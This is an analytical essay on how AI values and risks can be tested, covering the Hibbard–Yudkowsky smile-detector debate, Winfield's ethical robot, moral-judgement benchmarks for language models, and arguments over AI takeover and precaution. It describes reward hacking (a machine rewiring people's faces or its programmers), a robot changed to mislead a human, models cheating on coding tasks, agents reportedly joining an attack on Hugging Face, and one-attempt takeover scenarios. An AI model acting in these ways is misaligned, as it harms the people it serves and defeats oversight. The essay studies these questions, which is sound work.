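Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A computer can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels. To decide whether both count as smiles, it needs a rule about which differences matter. Suppose the training pictures are three human smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. The rules "smiling human faces" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all the labels, so the pictures don't determine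 which rule the machine will learn.

Hibbard's objection is strongest as a claim about judgement. A language model in 2026 can explain that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, and a more capable machine presumably could too. But in Hibbard's design the detector supplies the reward, and it may not use information available to the rest of the machine. A reader commenting on *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* similarly argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn human values, perhaps to manipulate people, and that the hard part is motivating it to serve those values.

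Yudkowsky's machine would also pass a simple test of stability. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful, it can make smiles in other ways, so its behavior can change even though its values have stayed the same. Engineers who compared the behavior of successive versions would see nothing wrong until a version gained that power.

Even a detector that accepted only human smiles could reward the wrong thing, because a machine could fix people's faces into permanent smiles. This would be a formalisation error, since people care about happiness and the detector measures smiling. Hibbard had also suggested using predictions of future happiness and measures such as health. These would make this failure less likely, but each could also differ from what people care about.

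Hibbard later gave up the part of his proposal that made the detector permanent, in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email exchange with Yudkowsky. He thought the machine should keep learning and aim to classify things as people generally do, since almost everyone agrees that a smiley face is not a human. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine rewarded for people's agreement might make tiny loudspeakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

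The change also shows that stability is not always desirable, because a permanent detector would keep any mistakes it had. One that kept learning might correct them, but it might also acquire new ones.

### What a test on held-out pictures would show

Engineers usually test a detector on held-out pictures, which they did not use to train it. Suppose they have 10,000 labelled pictures of people, train the detector on 8,000 and find that it labels all the other 2,000 correctly. This shows that it did not simply memorise the training pictures. By the 3/T rule, they can also be fairly confident that it will mislabel fewer than 0.15% of similar pictures.

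If none of the 2,000 pictures shows a doll, a statue or a drawing, a detector of human smiles and a detector of smile shapes will both get full marks, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army that he had never managed to trace to a source. In the story, researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in 100 photographs, and it then labelled another 100 correctly. On the Pentagon's own photographs it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Even if it never happened, the story shows how a detector can pass a held-out test for the wrong reason.

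The engineers could easily tell the two detectors apart by adding dolls, statues and drawings to the test. But they would have to think of each kind of picture and decide how to label it. The *Mona Lisa* counts as smiling if the task is to sort paintings, but not if the task is to find happy people. Yudkowsky also pointed out that new technology creates cases nobody has labelled. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, because nobody then faced that question. People have to settle such a case by moral argument before they can use it as a test.

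A machine that pursues a high score will also search for pictures the detector scores highly, and these may be very different from a random sample. Researchers can imitate this search. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published computer-evolved images that people could not recognise but that a leading network labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a detector can do well on ordinary pictures and still accept absurd ones. Hibbard could fairly reply that the network was primitive. A better test of his proposal would therefore use the best detector available, set a capable system to search for things it accepts, and have people examine what the system finds.

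### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore took up Hibbard's complaint in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Most people would think a person insane if he proposed to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, so Loosemore saw no reason to call a machine with the same plan superintelligent. He thought such scenarios relied on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that a machine cannot doubt its own conclusions, even when its makers protest. A machine as intelligent as its makers would know that its concepts were vague and its reasoning fallible. The makers could also give it "checking code" to compare its plans with their stated intentions.

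Yudkowsky had accepted that checking was a good idea, but warned that a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire the programmers. Loosemore replied that a machine required to check before acting would have to check before the rewiring. This answers the example well because it replaces a quantity to maximise with a rule about what must come first. The engineers still have to make the machine apply the rule as they intended, for instance by asking honestly and seeking permission even for small steps towards the rewiring.

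Understanding its makers' intentions would also help only if the machine wanted to carry them out. People evolved sexual desire because it led to children, but people who know this still use contraception.

Loosemore attributed crude literalism to one particular design, in which a machine reasons with explicit logical statements. He expected more sensible behaviour from a network in which many weak constraints act together, as he thought they did in the brain. He pointed out that there were no working general-purpose machines of the logical kind, while about seven billion people had the other kind of intelligence. The leading AI systems of 2026 are networks, so he was right to doubt that advanced AI had to be built on logic. But people also show that flexible intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. Researchers could test his proposal by giving a capable system a badly worded goal, a way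 to ask what the goal means, and something to gain by not asking.

### Winfield's robot

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested a robot programmed to protect others. Twice a second, a computer simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 moves the robot could make. The robot normally took a safe route to its goal. But if the simulation showed that a second robot, standing in for a person, was about to enter a square that represented a hole, the program chose the move least dangerous to the second robot, even if that put the first one at risk.

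When one robot was in danger, the rescuer intercepted it every time. Winfield and his colleagues then put two robots in danger at once. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save one, but Winfield (2014) reports in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* that it sometimes dithered. It started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other and changed direction until it was too late to help either.

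Nobody had programmed the robot to dither, so this was a real experiment on running code. It exposed a fault that someone reading the rule could easily miss. The rule favoured a rescue at each moment, but nothing made the robot finish the rescue it had begun. An engineer could fix this by making the robot keep to its first choice. Winfield and his colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing whom to rescue, partly because they thought ethicists should decide it. If one of the two in danger were a child and the other an adult, we could not learn from any number of runs whom the robot ought to save.

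The programmers had supplied all the moral judgement. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes a suitably modest assessment that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that the ability to help people can serve other values equally well. They built a robot that predicted which of two buttons a supposed human was approaching and pointed to the correct one if she was about to choose wrongly. Changing one line of code made the robot go to the correct button itself and ignore her, and another version of that line made it direct her to the wrong button. They called the result "hardly surprising", but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a machine that knows how to help people will do so.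 It also shows that a machine's values can change without any growth in its capabilities, for example if a hacker alters that line.

### Tests of moral judgement in language models

In the original Turing test, people try to tell a computer's answers from a human's. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a version about morality, and another in which judges decide whose answers are morally better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried modified versions of both with OpenAI's GPT-4. They had 68 students explain why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, were or were not wrong, then paired the best explanation for each act with one from GPT-4.

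A group of 286 American adults compared the pairs of explanations without knowing that a computer had written one in each pair. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher on seven of ten measures, including fairness, trustworthiness and how far they agreed. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. After learning about the computer, 80% of the participants identified its explanation more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the test of quality but was distinguishable from a person, possibly because its answers seemed too good, though word choice and length may also have helped participants identify it.

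This is evidence that a 2023 model could write moral explanations that people like. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because the cases were short and explaining fluently why armed robbery is wrong requires little judgement. It provides almost no evidence of how the model would act.

Newer research distinguishes moral performance, or giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, or giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a warning by Julia Haas and colleagues about a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that many tests use ready-made stories in which the morally relevant facts are obvious. They propose testing whether a model can pick out those facts, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach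 a coherent judgement and recognise when it needs more information.

Researchers disagree about how well current models do on such tests. The MoReBench benchmark scores models' analyses of moral dilemmas against lists of criteria written by philosophers, and the best models did worse than one might expect. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the comparison is unfair because the philosophers listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models wrote ordinary answers. When they asked models to write lists too, those from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points on 100 dilemmas, compared with scores of 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models'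 scores by an average of 18 points.

The low scores were therefore partly due to the test. But a longer list is more likely to include any given point, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86% of the points even though its ordinary answers scored only 54%. So the new test mainly shows that models can identify which considerations could matter, and a model that can do this may still give too much weight to a trivial one.

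Other experiments add irrelevant details to a case. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that these details affected how many morally relevant features eight models listed, but had little effect on the meaning of the lists. Zhu and Lazar cite another experiment, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30% even in fairly clear cases. The two results are compatible, because a model may identify the same facts each time but weigh them differently.

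### Whether the models have stable values

The claim that a model's values will stay the same assumes that it has values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. They found that more capable models made more coherent choices. For example, these models seldom preferred outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coherent values can still be wrong, since GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others.

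In the same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' apparent cultural values changed with the format of the questions. They also found that a model's answers on some cultural topics poorly predicted its answers on others.

One of the most direct tests came in November 2026, when Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two acts was morally worse (*Do large language models rank moral values?*). The two acts violated different principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not harming people physically. The acts were in six groups of differing severity, and each model saw every pair in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices.

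The model's usual choices fitted a single ranking of the principles in 36 of the 60 sets, but the model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight. Wasson and colleagues then compared each set with the one that presented the same pairs in reverse order. The order alone changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

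When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have nearly the same tidy ranking, although most of their separate sets were unstable. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model compares three acts, A, B and C:

| Which act the model calls worse | First order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
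| A rather than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B rather than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A rather than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model usually rates A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, which is a cycle. In the reverse order, the cycle runs the other way. Averaging the two orders gives a consistent ranking, with A worse than B and B worse than C, but the model does not follow that ranking in either order.

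Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, which could have produced some of the coherence they found. The averaging alone doesn't explain why coherence rose with capability. More capable models may have more consistent preferences between outcomes while remaining inconsistent about moral principles. Wasson and colleagues recorded the models' first response without letting them reason, and reasoning might have changed their answers. People's moral choices also depend on order and wording, but few would conclude that people have no values.

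Neither result directly tests whether a model's values stay stable as its capability grows. Mazeika and colleagues compared different models, which can differ in more than capability. A better experiment would follow one model through further training, ask it the same questions in many wordings and orders, and check whether its conduct changed as well as its answers. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious on unrelated subjects, shows that a model's apparent values can change greatly without its trainers intending it.

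### What thought experiments and moral argument add

The smiling-face dispute began with a thought experiment, which was informative without anyone building the machine. If someone defines happiness as smiling, one imagined case of a miserable person with a fixed smile refutes the definition, provided the case is possible. A thought experiment gives much less support to a prediction that engineers will build such a machine, or that training will give it that definition, because those predictions depend on facts about engineering and training.

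Hibbard used thought experiments himself. In 2001 he warned that a machine told to maximise average happiness might kill unhappy people. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, an average of 6. If the machine kills the third, the average rises to 8.5. In 2006 he proposed counting a dead person as maximally unhappy. With a minimum score of 0, killing the third person then lowers the average from 6 to about 5.7. Hibbard found the fault by imagining a bad result and proposed a correction because he judged that result morally wrong, without anyone running a program.

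The correction removes one objection, but others remain. A machine could raise all three scores to 10 by giving people a pleasure-producing drug against their will. Most people would object to this, and their objection is evidence that they value something besides feeling happy. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, and many say no. In surveys Felipe De Brigard published in 2010, people imagined that they were already in such a machine, and many did not want to leave. So part of the resistance to plugging in, and perhaps to the drug, may be a preference for the life people are used to.

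Surveys like these can show whether an intuition is widespread and whether it depends on an irrelevant detail. An intuition that reverses when someone tells the story in a different order deserves less trust. The surveys cannot show that a stable, widely shared intuition is correct, because most people once accepted slavery. People can use moral argument to criticise even a popular view, for example by showing that it conflicts with a principle its supporters refuse to give up.

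### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would agree. He gave the example of someone who chooses box A because she thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense she wants box B.

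In the 2006 exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky connected this idea to the training pictures, some of which people might want to label differently if they knew more. A woman who labels a picture of a smiling man "happy" would change the label if she learned that someone had forced him to smile. A detector trained on her original labels would learn her mistake, but Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out the label she would choose with better information.

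Researchers could test several parts of this proposal, including whether people change their minds and move closer together when they are better informed. Since the 1990s, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues have run "deliberative polls", in which a random group of people answer questions, study balanced information, discuss it and answer again. Their opinions often change. If informed people regularly moved further apart on moral questions, there would be fewer shared wishes for an AI to follow.

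Researchers could also test whether an AI can predict these changes. They could ask it to predict each person's final opinions, keep the predictions secret, give the people the information, and then compare the predictions with the opinions they report. This would be a better held-out test than one with pictures, because the people themselves would supply the answers after learning more. Researchers could also vary the order in which different groups receive the same information. If the order strongly affected people's final opinions, there might be no single answer to what they would want if they knew more.

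These experiments cover a few days of learning. Nobody can observe what a person would want after thinking for a thousand years, or after becoming the person she wishes she were, so an AI would have to predict that by extrapolating from smaller changes.

Even a perfect prediction of what people would agree on after enough reflection would leave open whether an AI ought to follow it. Well-informed people might agree to treat animals cruelly, and the animals would have no say. If whatever people would agree on is right by definition, then experiments on how people change their minds would be good evidence about which values are right. But that definition is itself a claim in moral philosophy, and its supporters would have to defend it by argument.

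## Whether to believe or act before a test is possible

Nobody can observe transformative AI before someone builds it, but people have to decide now what to believe about it and what to do. Much of their disagreement is about who has to supply evidence and how strong it must be before others should take a claim seriously.

### Sumpter and Häggström on the intelligence explosion

*Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013) describes science as a loop in which people build a model, make predictions, test them against data and revise the model. Sumpter, an applied mathematician, found nothing logically wrong with the arguments he had read about superintelligent machines, but he called them nonsense because they had lost contact with data.

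Sumpter imagines a woman in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees her first chariot and foresees flying machines that drop bombs on cities. Her neighbours tell her to get on with the harvest, so she builds a four-wheeled wagon to carry the crops. She was right about the bombers, but Sumpter sides with the neighbours because one passing chariot was good evidence that people could build a wagon and almost no evidence about bombers.

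Olle Häggström, another mathematician, had published the essay on his blog and answered it the next day in *No nonsense* (2013). He accepted the loop as a test of science but denied that the intelligence explosion fails it. Nobody has tested whether a newborn baby would survive half an hour in fuming nitric acid, yet chemistry and physiology leave no doubt that it would not. Climate scientists forecast the climate of 2100 by combining processes they can study today, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. Häggström admitted that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on far weaker foundations.

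His reply shows that a forecast can be scientific before anyone can test it directly. How credible it is depends on whether people have tested its parts and know how they fit together. For the intelligence explosion, an essential part is the returns to research. These can be studied scientifically, but the data are poor, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate was 0.96 or 0.32 depending on the formula.

Häggström also thought Sumpter had inferred that an explosion is improbable from how much harder it is to achieve than, say, a robot that can walk in a light wind. He countered with the example of a half marathon that he had finished in all 16 of his attempts. He put his chance of finishing the next one at 0.97, only slightly below the 0.995 he gave for completing the first 500 metres, although the whole race is 42 times as long.

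Sumpter answered in the comments that he had not called an explosion unlikely. He said that past races provide a good model of a runner, but he didn't know whether to model AI progress on biology, computer chips or game-playing programs. Some plausible models predicted an explosion and others did not. By "nonsense" he meant that the idea had too little evidence to compete for limited research money.

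So the two men disagreed less about what to believe than about what to fund. Sumpter's complaint is also less true now that forecasters can make yearly predictions about measures such as METR's time horizons and check them. If his standard were used to decide funding, a question that nobody has studied could never qualify, because collecting data costs money.

### The burden of proof as a starting probability

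Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, suggested that people who call a forecast too wild to believe have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, hardly any new companies become the next Google, so a founder who says hers will needs strong evidence. Similarly, if humanity's past and future add up to 100,000 centuries, the chance that this one is the most important is 1 in 100,000 before we look at any evidence.

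Karnofsky also considered how long people had been trying to build such an AI, which was about 65 years in 2021. We can treat this like the program that had run for *T* hours without failing, which had a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* hours. The chance of another 15 years without success is then 65/80, which leaves about a 19% chance of success by 2036. A report that Karnofsky cited used more elaborate versions of this reasoning, and its best estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

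Karnofsky estimated the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He needed evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6.7 to move from 13% to 50%. Someone who started at 1 in 100,000 would need a factor of about 100,000 to reach 50%. Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence from AI research and still reach opposite conclusions.

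The starting point of 1 in 100,000 is too simple if this century is unlike one picked at random, and it is: the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and computers are less than a century old. But Karnofsky's alternative also depends on judgments about what counts as trying to build transformative AI and how hard the task is. Several of the reports he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run.

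In 2012 Karnofsky objected to staking everyone's future on a theory without experiments. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had become an advocate of work on AI risk. He used to be pessimistic about almost any project without a feedback loop, but in the history of philanthropy he found many people who had achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning. He had also assumed that AI experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, but then found that no established field studied the question.

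He said he had allowed for survivorship bias, the tendency to remember the thinkers who turned out to be right. However, the published summary gives no count of those who were wrong, so it is hard to judge how far the history supports him. His change of mind also does not affect the 2012 objection, which was about switching a machine on rather than forecasting one.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe are falsifiable

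A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI trained by anything like current methods will acquire strange goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The three run Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

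Critics ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about existing systems, as Hanson's rule requires. This request is reasonable, since it doesn't require producing a murderous superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendly words are little evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it said such things. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. Perhaps she does, they say, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

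The comparison is weaker than it looks, since people have eaten many coworkers' cookies and know that poisoners are rare, but they have no such record for machines that gain the power to take over. If training would make a chatbot sound friendly whatever its goals were, the Bayes factor of its friendly words is close to 1. But millions of people also use chatbots in situations outside the training data. Good conduct there is better evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares should give it some weight.

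Their book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien drives, including models that cheated on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are human and rare. They are right that the list is weak evidence of alien drives, but human faults in a superhumanly powerful machine would not be reassuring. Their rarity is also limited comfort, since about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face less than eight months after the essay appeared.

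The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If the theory does predict such plotting, it is falsifiable and there is some evidence against it. Their complaint applies better to defenders who drop a prediction once it fails.

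Whether we can test a claim also depends on which rival claim we compare it with. Suppose two engineers agree that a river will rise every day this week, but one expects the dam to break on Sunday and the other expects it to hold. Measuring the river on Wednesday could refute someone who said it would not rise, but it can't show which engineer is right. The optimist's forecast is as untestable that day as the pessimist's. Similarly, nobody can yet test the belief that ordinary engineering will keep superhuman AI safe.

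People who expect a sudden takeover have sometimes said what would prove them wrong. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), one of them said they would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed the most demanding hour-long Turing test and life was still much the same two years later. This is a genuine test of their view, but it can't help anyone decide what to do before such an AI exists.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

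In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, but nobody has comparable records for human extinction caused by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that a good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. No one has watched a large asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the size that would cause a global catastrophe. No similar relationship connects the failures of today's chatbots with the probability of extinction.

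Until a test is possible, we have to rely on the forecaster's judgement. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the skilled forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more.

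A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. If they forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts, under one common scoring rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, still far more than anyone makes about comparable questions.

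Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use these estimates to set policy, because a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason not to treat 3% as a measurement, but a government that takes no precautions is also relying on an estimate.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who takes the risk seriously, has another objection to a single "probability of doom". In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he points out that the outcome depends on what people choose to do. A decision-maker therefore needs at least two figures, one for the risk if she takes a precaution and one for the risk if she does not.

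### When people may get only one attempt

Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by building them, seeing what went wrong and correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for superintelligence, because developers can correct their mistakes only until an AI is able to overpower people. After that, one serious mistake would kill the people who might have corrected it. So any safety method must work the first time an AI has that power, though nobody could have tested it under those conditions.

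In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if trial and error can solve the problem, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers who want to reduce the risk from AI should mostly prepare for the case in which it can't.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that trial and error will work, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 20% chance that it will fail, in which case the risk is 50%. The two cases contribute 0.8% and 10% to the total risk, so the second accounts for about 93% of it. Halving the risk in the easier case would remove 0.4 percentage points. Research on the harder case would only have to cut the risk there from 50% to 48% to do as much good. But it is difficult to know whether the research achieves even that, because we would normally find out by trial and error. We also can't tell from the calculation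 whether 20% is the right figure.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp line will separate the safe period from the dangerous one. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through similar intermediate stages, during which people can observe problems and fix them. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found faults and corrected them.

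Gradual progress would help, since each system would more closely resemble the next. But testing earlier systems is useful only if they show the faults of the first really dangerous one, and Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine would behave well in every such test. Developers also have to notice the faults and stop to fix them. The one-attempt argument is therefore right that the last step comes without a full test, but wrong if it means people can learn nothing useful beforehand.

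*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* explores a middle course in which developers would start with a fairly powerful machine that accepts correction in familiar settings, then carefully iterate towards one that accepts it everywhere. It presents the idea sympathetically, but still describes trying to build a correctable superintelligence as reckless and likely to fail.

Nielsen adds that a fully convincing demonstration could be dangerous. The best proof that an AI could help a teenager destroy the world would be a working recipe, and publishing it would create the danger. He therefore welcomes some of the vagueness that critics complain about. A persuasive warning may also lead people to take precautions, and then nobody can observe whether the disaster would have happened without them.

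This explains why a danger could be real without a public demonstration. The lack of a demonstration is not evidence of the danger, because there would also be no demonstration if there were no danger. It also doesn't excuse every vague argument, because researchers can show a dangerous recipe to a few trusted reviewers, or test whether an AI can do a harmless task that requires the same skills.

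### When the test could be the disaster

During the Second World War, physicists had to judge whether an atomic bomb was safe to test before they could explode one. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing more heat, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Exploding a bomb would settle the question, but if Teller's fear was correct, nobody would survive to use the answer. Hans Bethe calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

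A 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues argued that a fusion reaction in air would die out, because very hot air loses energy as radiation faster than the fusion of nitrogen can supply it. In the worst case they considered, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the day could produce. The report still described the argument as complex and short of experimental support, and recommended further work.

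Another calculation about nuclear reactions went wrong eight years later, in March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen mentions the test as a case in which physicists overlooked a crucial reaction. Fast neutrons split lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, and produced extra tritium that fed the explosion. The designers had assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

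Running the test exposed the mistake, as critics of untested arguments would expect, but it also caused the harm. The explosion released 2.5 times the predicted energy. An equally large error in the fusion gains would have exceeded the margin of 1.6 in the atmospheric calculation, so the safety of the 1945 test depended on the bomb staying well below those temperatures. When a test could be catastrophic, an argument for going ahead needs a margin much larger than the errors experts in the field have made before.

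Sometimes natural events have already provided the evidence that a test would. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years. Physicists estimated that these rays had caused as many such collisions as 100,000 complete runs of the collider. If the two kinds of collision are equally dangerous, the 3/T rule puts the risk from one run at no more than about 3 in 100,000.

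Critics found two gaps in this argument. The products of a cosmic-ray collision fly through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, whereas some of the collider's might move slowly enough to stay inside it. People can also make this observation only on a planet that survived. Physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even very fast particles. Cosmic rays strike these stars too, and many of the stars have lasted billions of years.

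Nielsen discusses a similar argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of ice from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. If a seed crystal could form easily by chance, it would have formed in the oceans long ago. But this offers little reassurance about a designed crystal, because even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules might never have occurred by chance. Advanced AI is also designed. Nature has produced human intelligence, but not a machine that can copy itself onto thousands of computers in an afternoon, so AI developers have no equivalent of the cosmic rays.

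### Acting on a small probability

Someone can reasonably take a precaution against a danger that she thinks is probably not real, as people do when they insure a house. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and the possible loss is 100. She gives a probability of 0.05 to the danger being real, in which case the loss will happen unless the precaution prevents it. The precaution works half the time, so it lowers the probability of the loss to 0.025. The expected saving is

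(0.05 − 0.025) × 100 = 2.5.

This is more than the cost, so she should take the precaution even though she is 95% sure the danger isn't real. It would be worthwhile at any probability of danger above 2%.

Suppose that she could learn from a perfect experiment whether the danger is real, and that nothing could go wrong before the result came in. If she waits, she will take the precaution only if she needs it.

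| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Take the precaution now | 1 + 0.025 × 100 = 3.5 |
| Wait for the experiment | 0.05 × (1 + 50) = 2.55 |

Waiting is the best choice here, but it becomes less attractive as the chance *q* that a real danger strikes before the experiment ends increases. The expected loss from waiting is then 2.55 + 2.45*q*, so waiting is better only if *q* is below about 0.39.

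Real experiments are seldom perfect. Suppose hers has a 60% chance of showing a warning sign if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it is not. A warning sign would raise her probability from 5% to about 7.3%, and its absence would lower it to about 3.4%. Both are above 2%, so she would take the precaution whatever the result and has no reason to wait. If the precaution cost 3 instead, she would need a probability above 6%. The same experiment could then change her decision and might be worth running first.

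An experiment therefore matters more when the precaution requires a large sacrifice. Critics who say "test it first" have a good case against measures that do, such as banning a useful technology, provided that the test can finish in time and could change the decision. Their case is much weaker when the precaution requires little sacrifice.

The calculation also assumes that the precaution doesn't make things worse. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, discussed a comparison of AI risk work to defusing a bomb. He worried that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Nielsen's example is research that makes chatbots better behaved, which also makes them more profitable and so speeds up the development of more dangerous systems.

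If the precaution has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by half, it lowers the risk by only a tenth on average. The expected saving falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the precaution is no longer worth its cost.

If a possible loss is large enough, any precaution against it could seem worthwhile, even when the argument for it is weak. In his 2012 review, Karnofsky rejected the claim that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify donating to Yudkowsky's institute, and noted that the institute's leading members did too. Weighing a precaution against the size of a possible loss is useful only when people can give some grounds for the probability of the loss and for the effect of the precaution.

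According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, supported the continued growth of AI safety research but thought that people had not examined the classic arguments for it carefully enough, given the money and careers already committed. These views are consistent because research is fairly cheap and may show whether the arguments are sound.

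### Evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI can change faster than researchers can collect good evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

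In 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of evidence can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades insisting that the science on smoking was not settled. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, so requiring governments to wait for evidence would reward companies for not collecting or publishing it. Casper and his colleagues recommended laws whose first purpose is to produce information.

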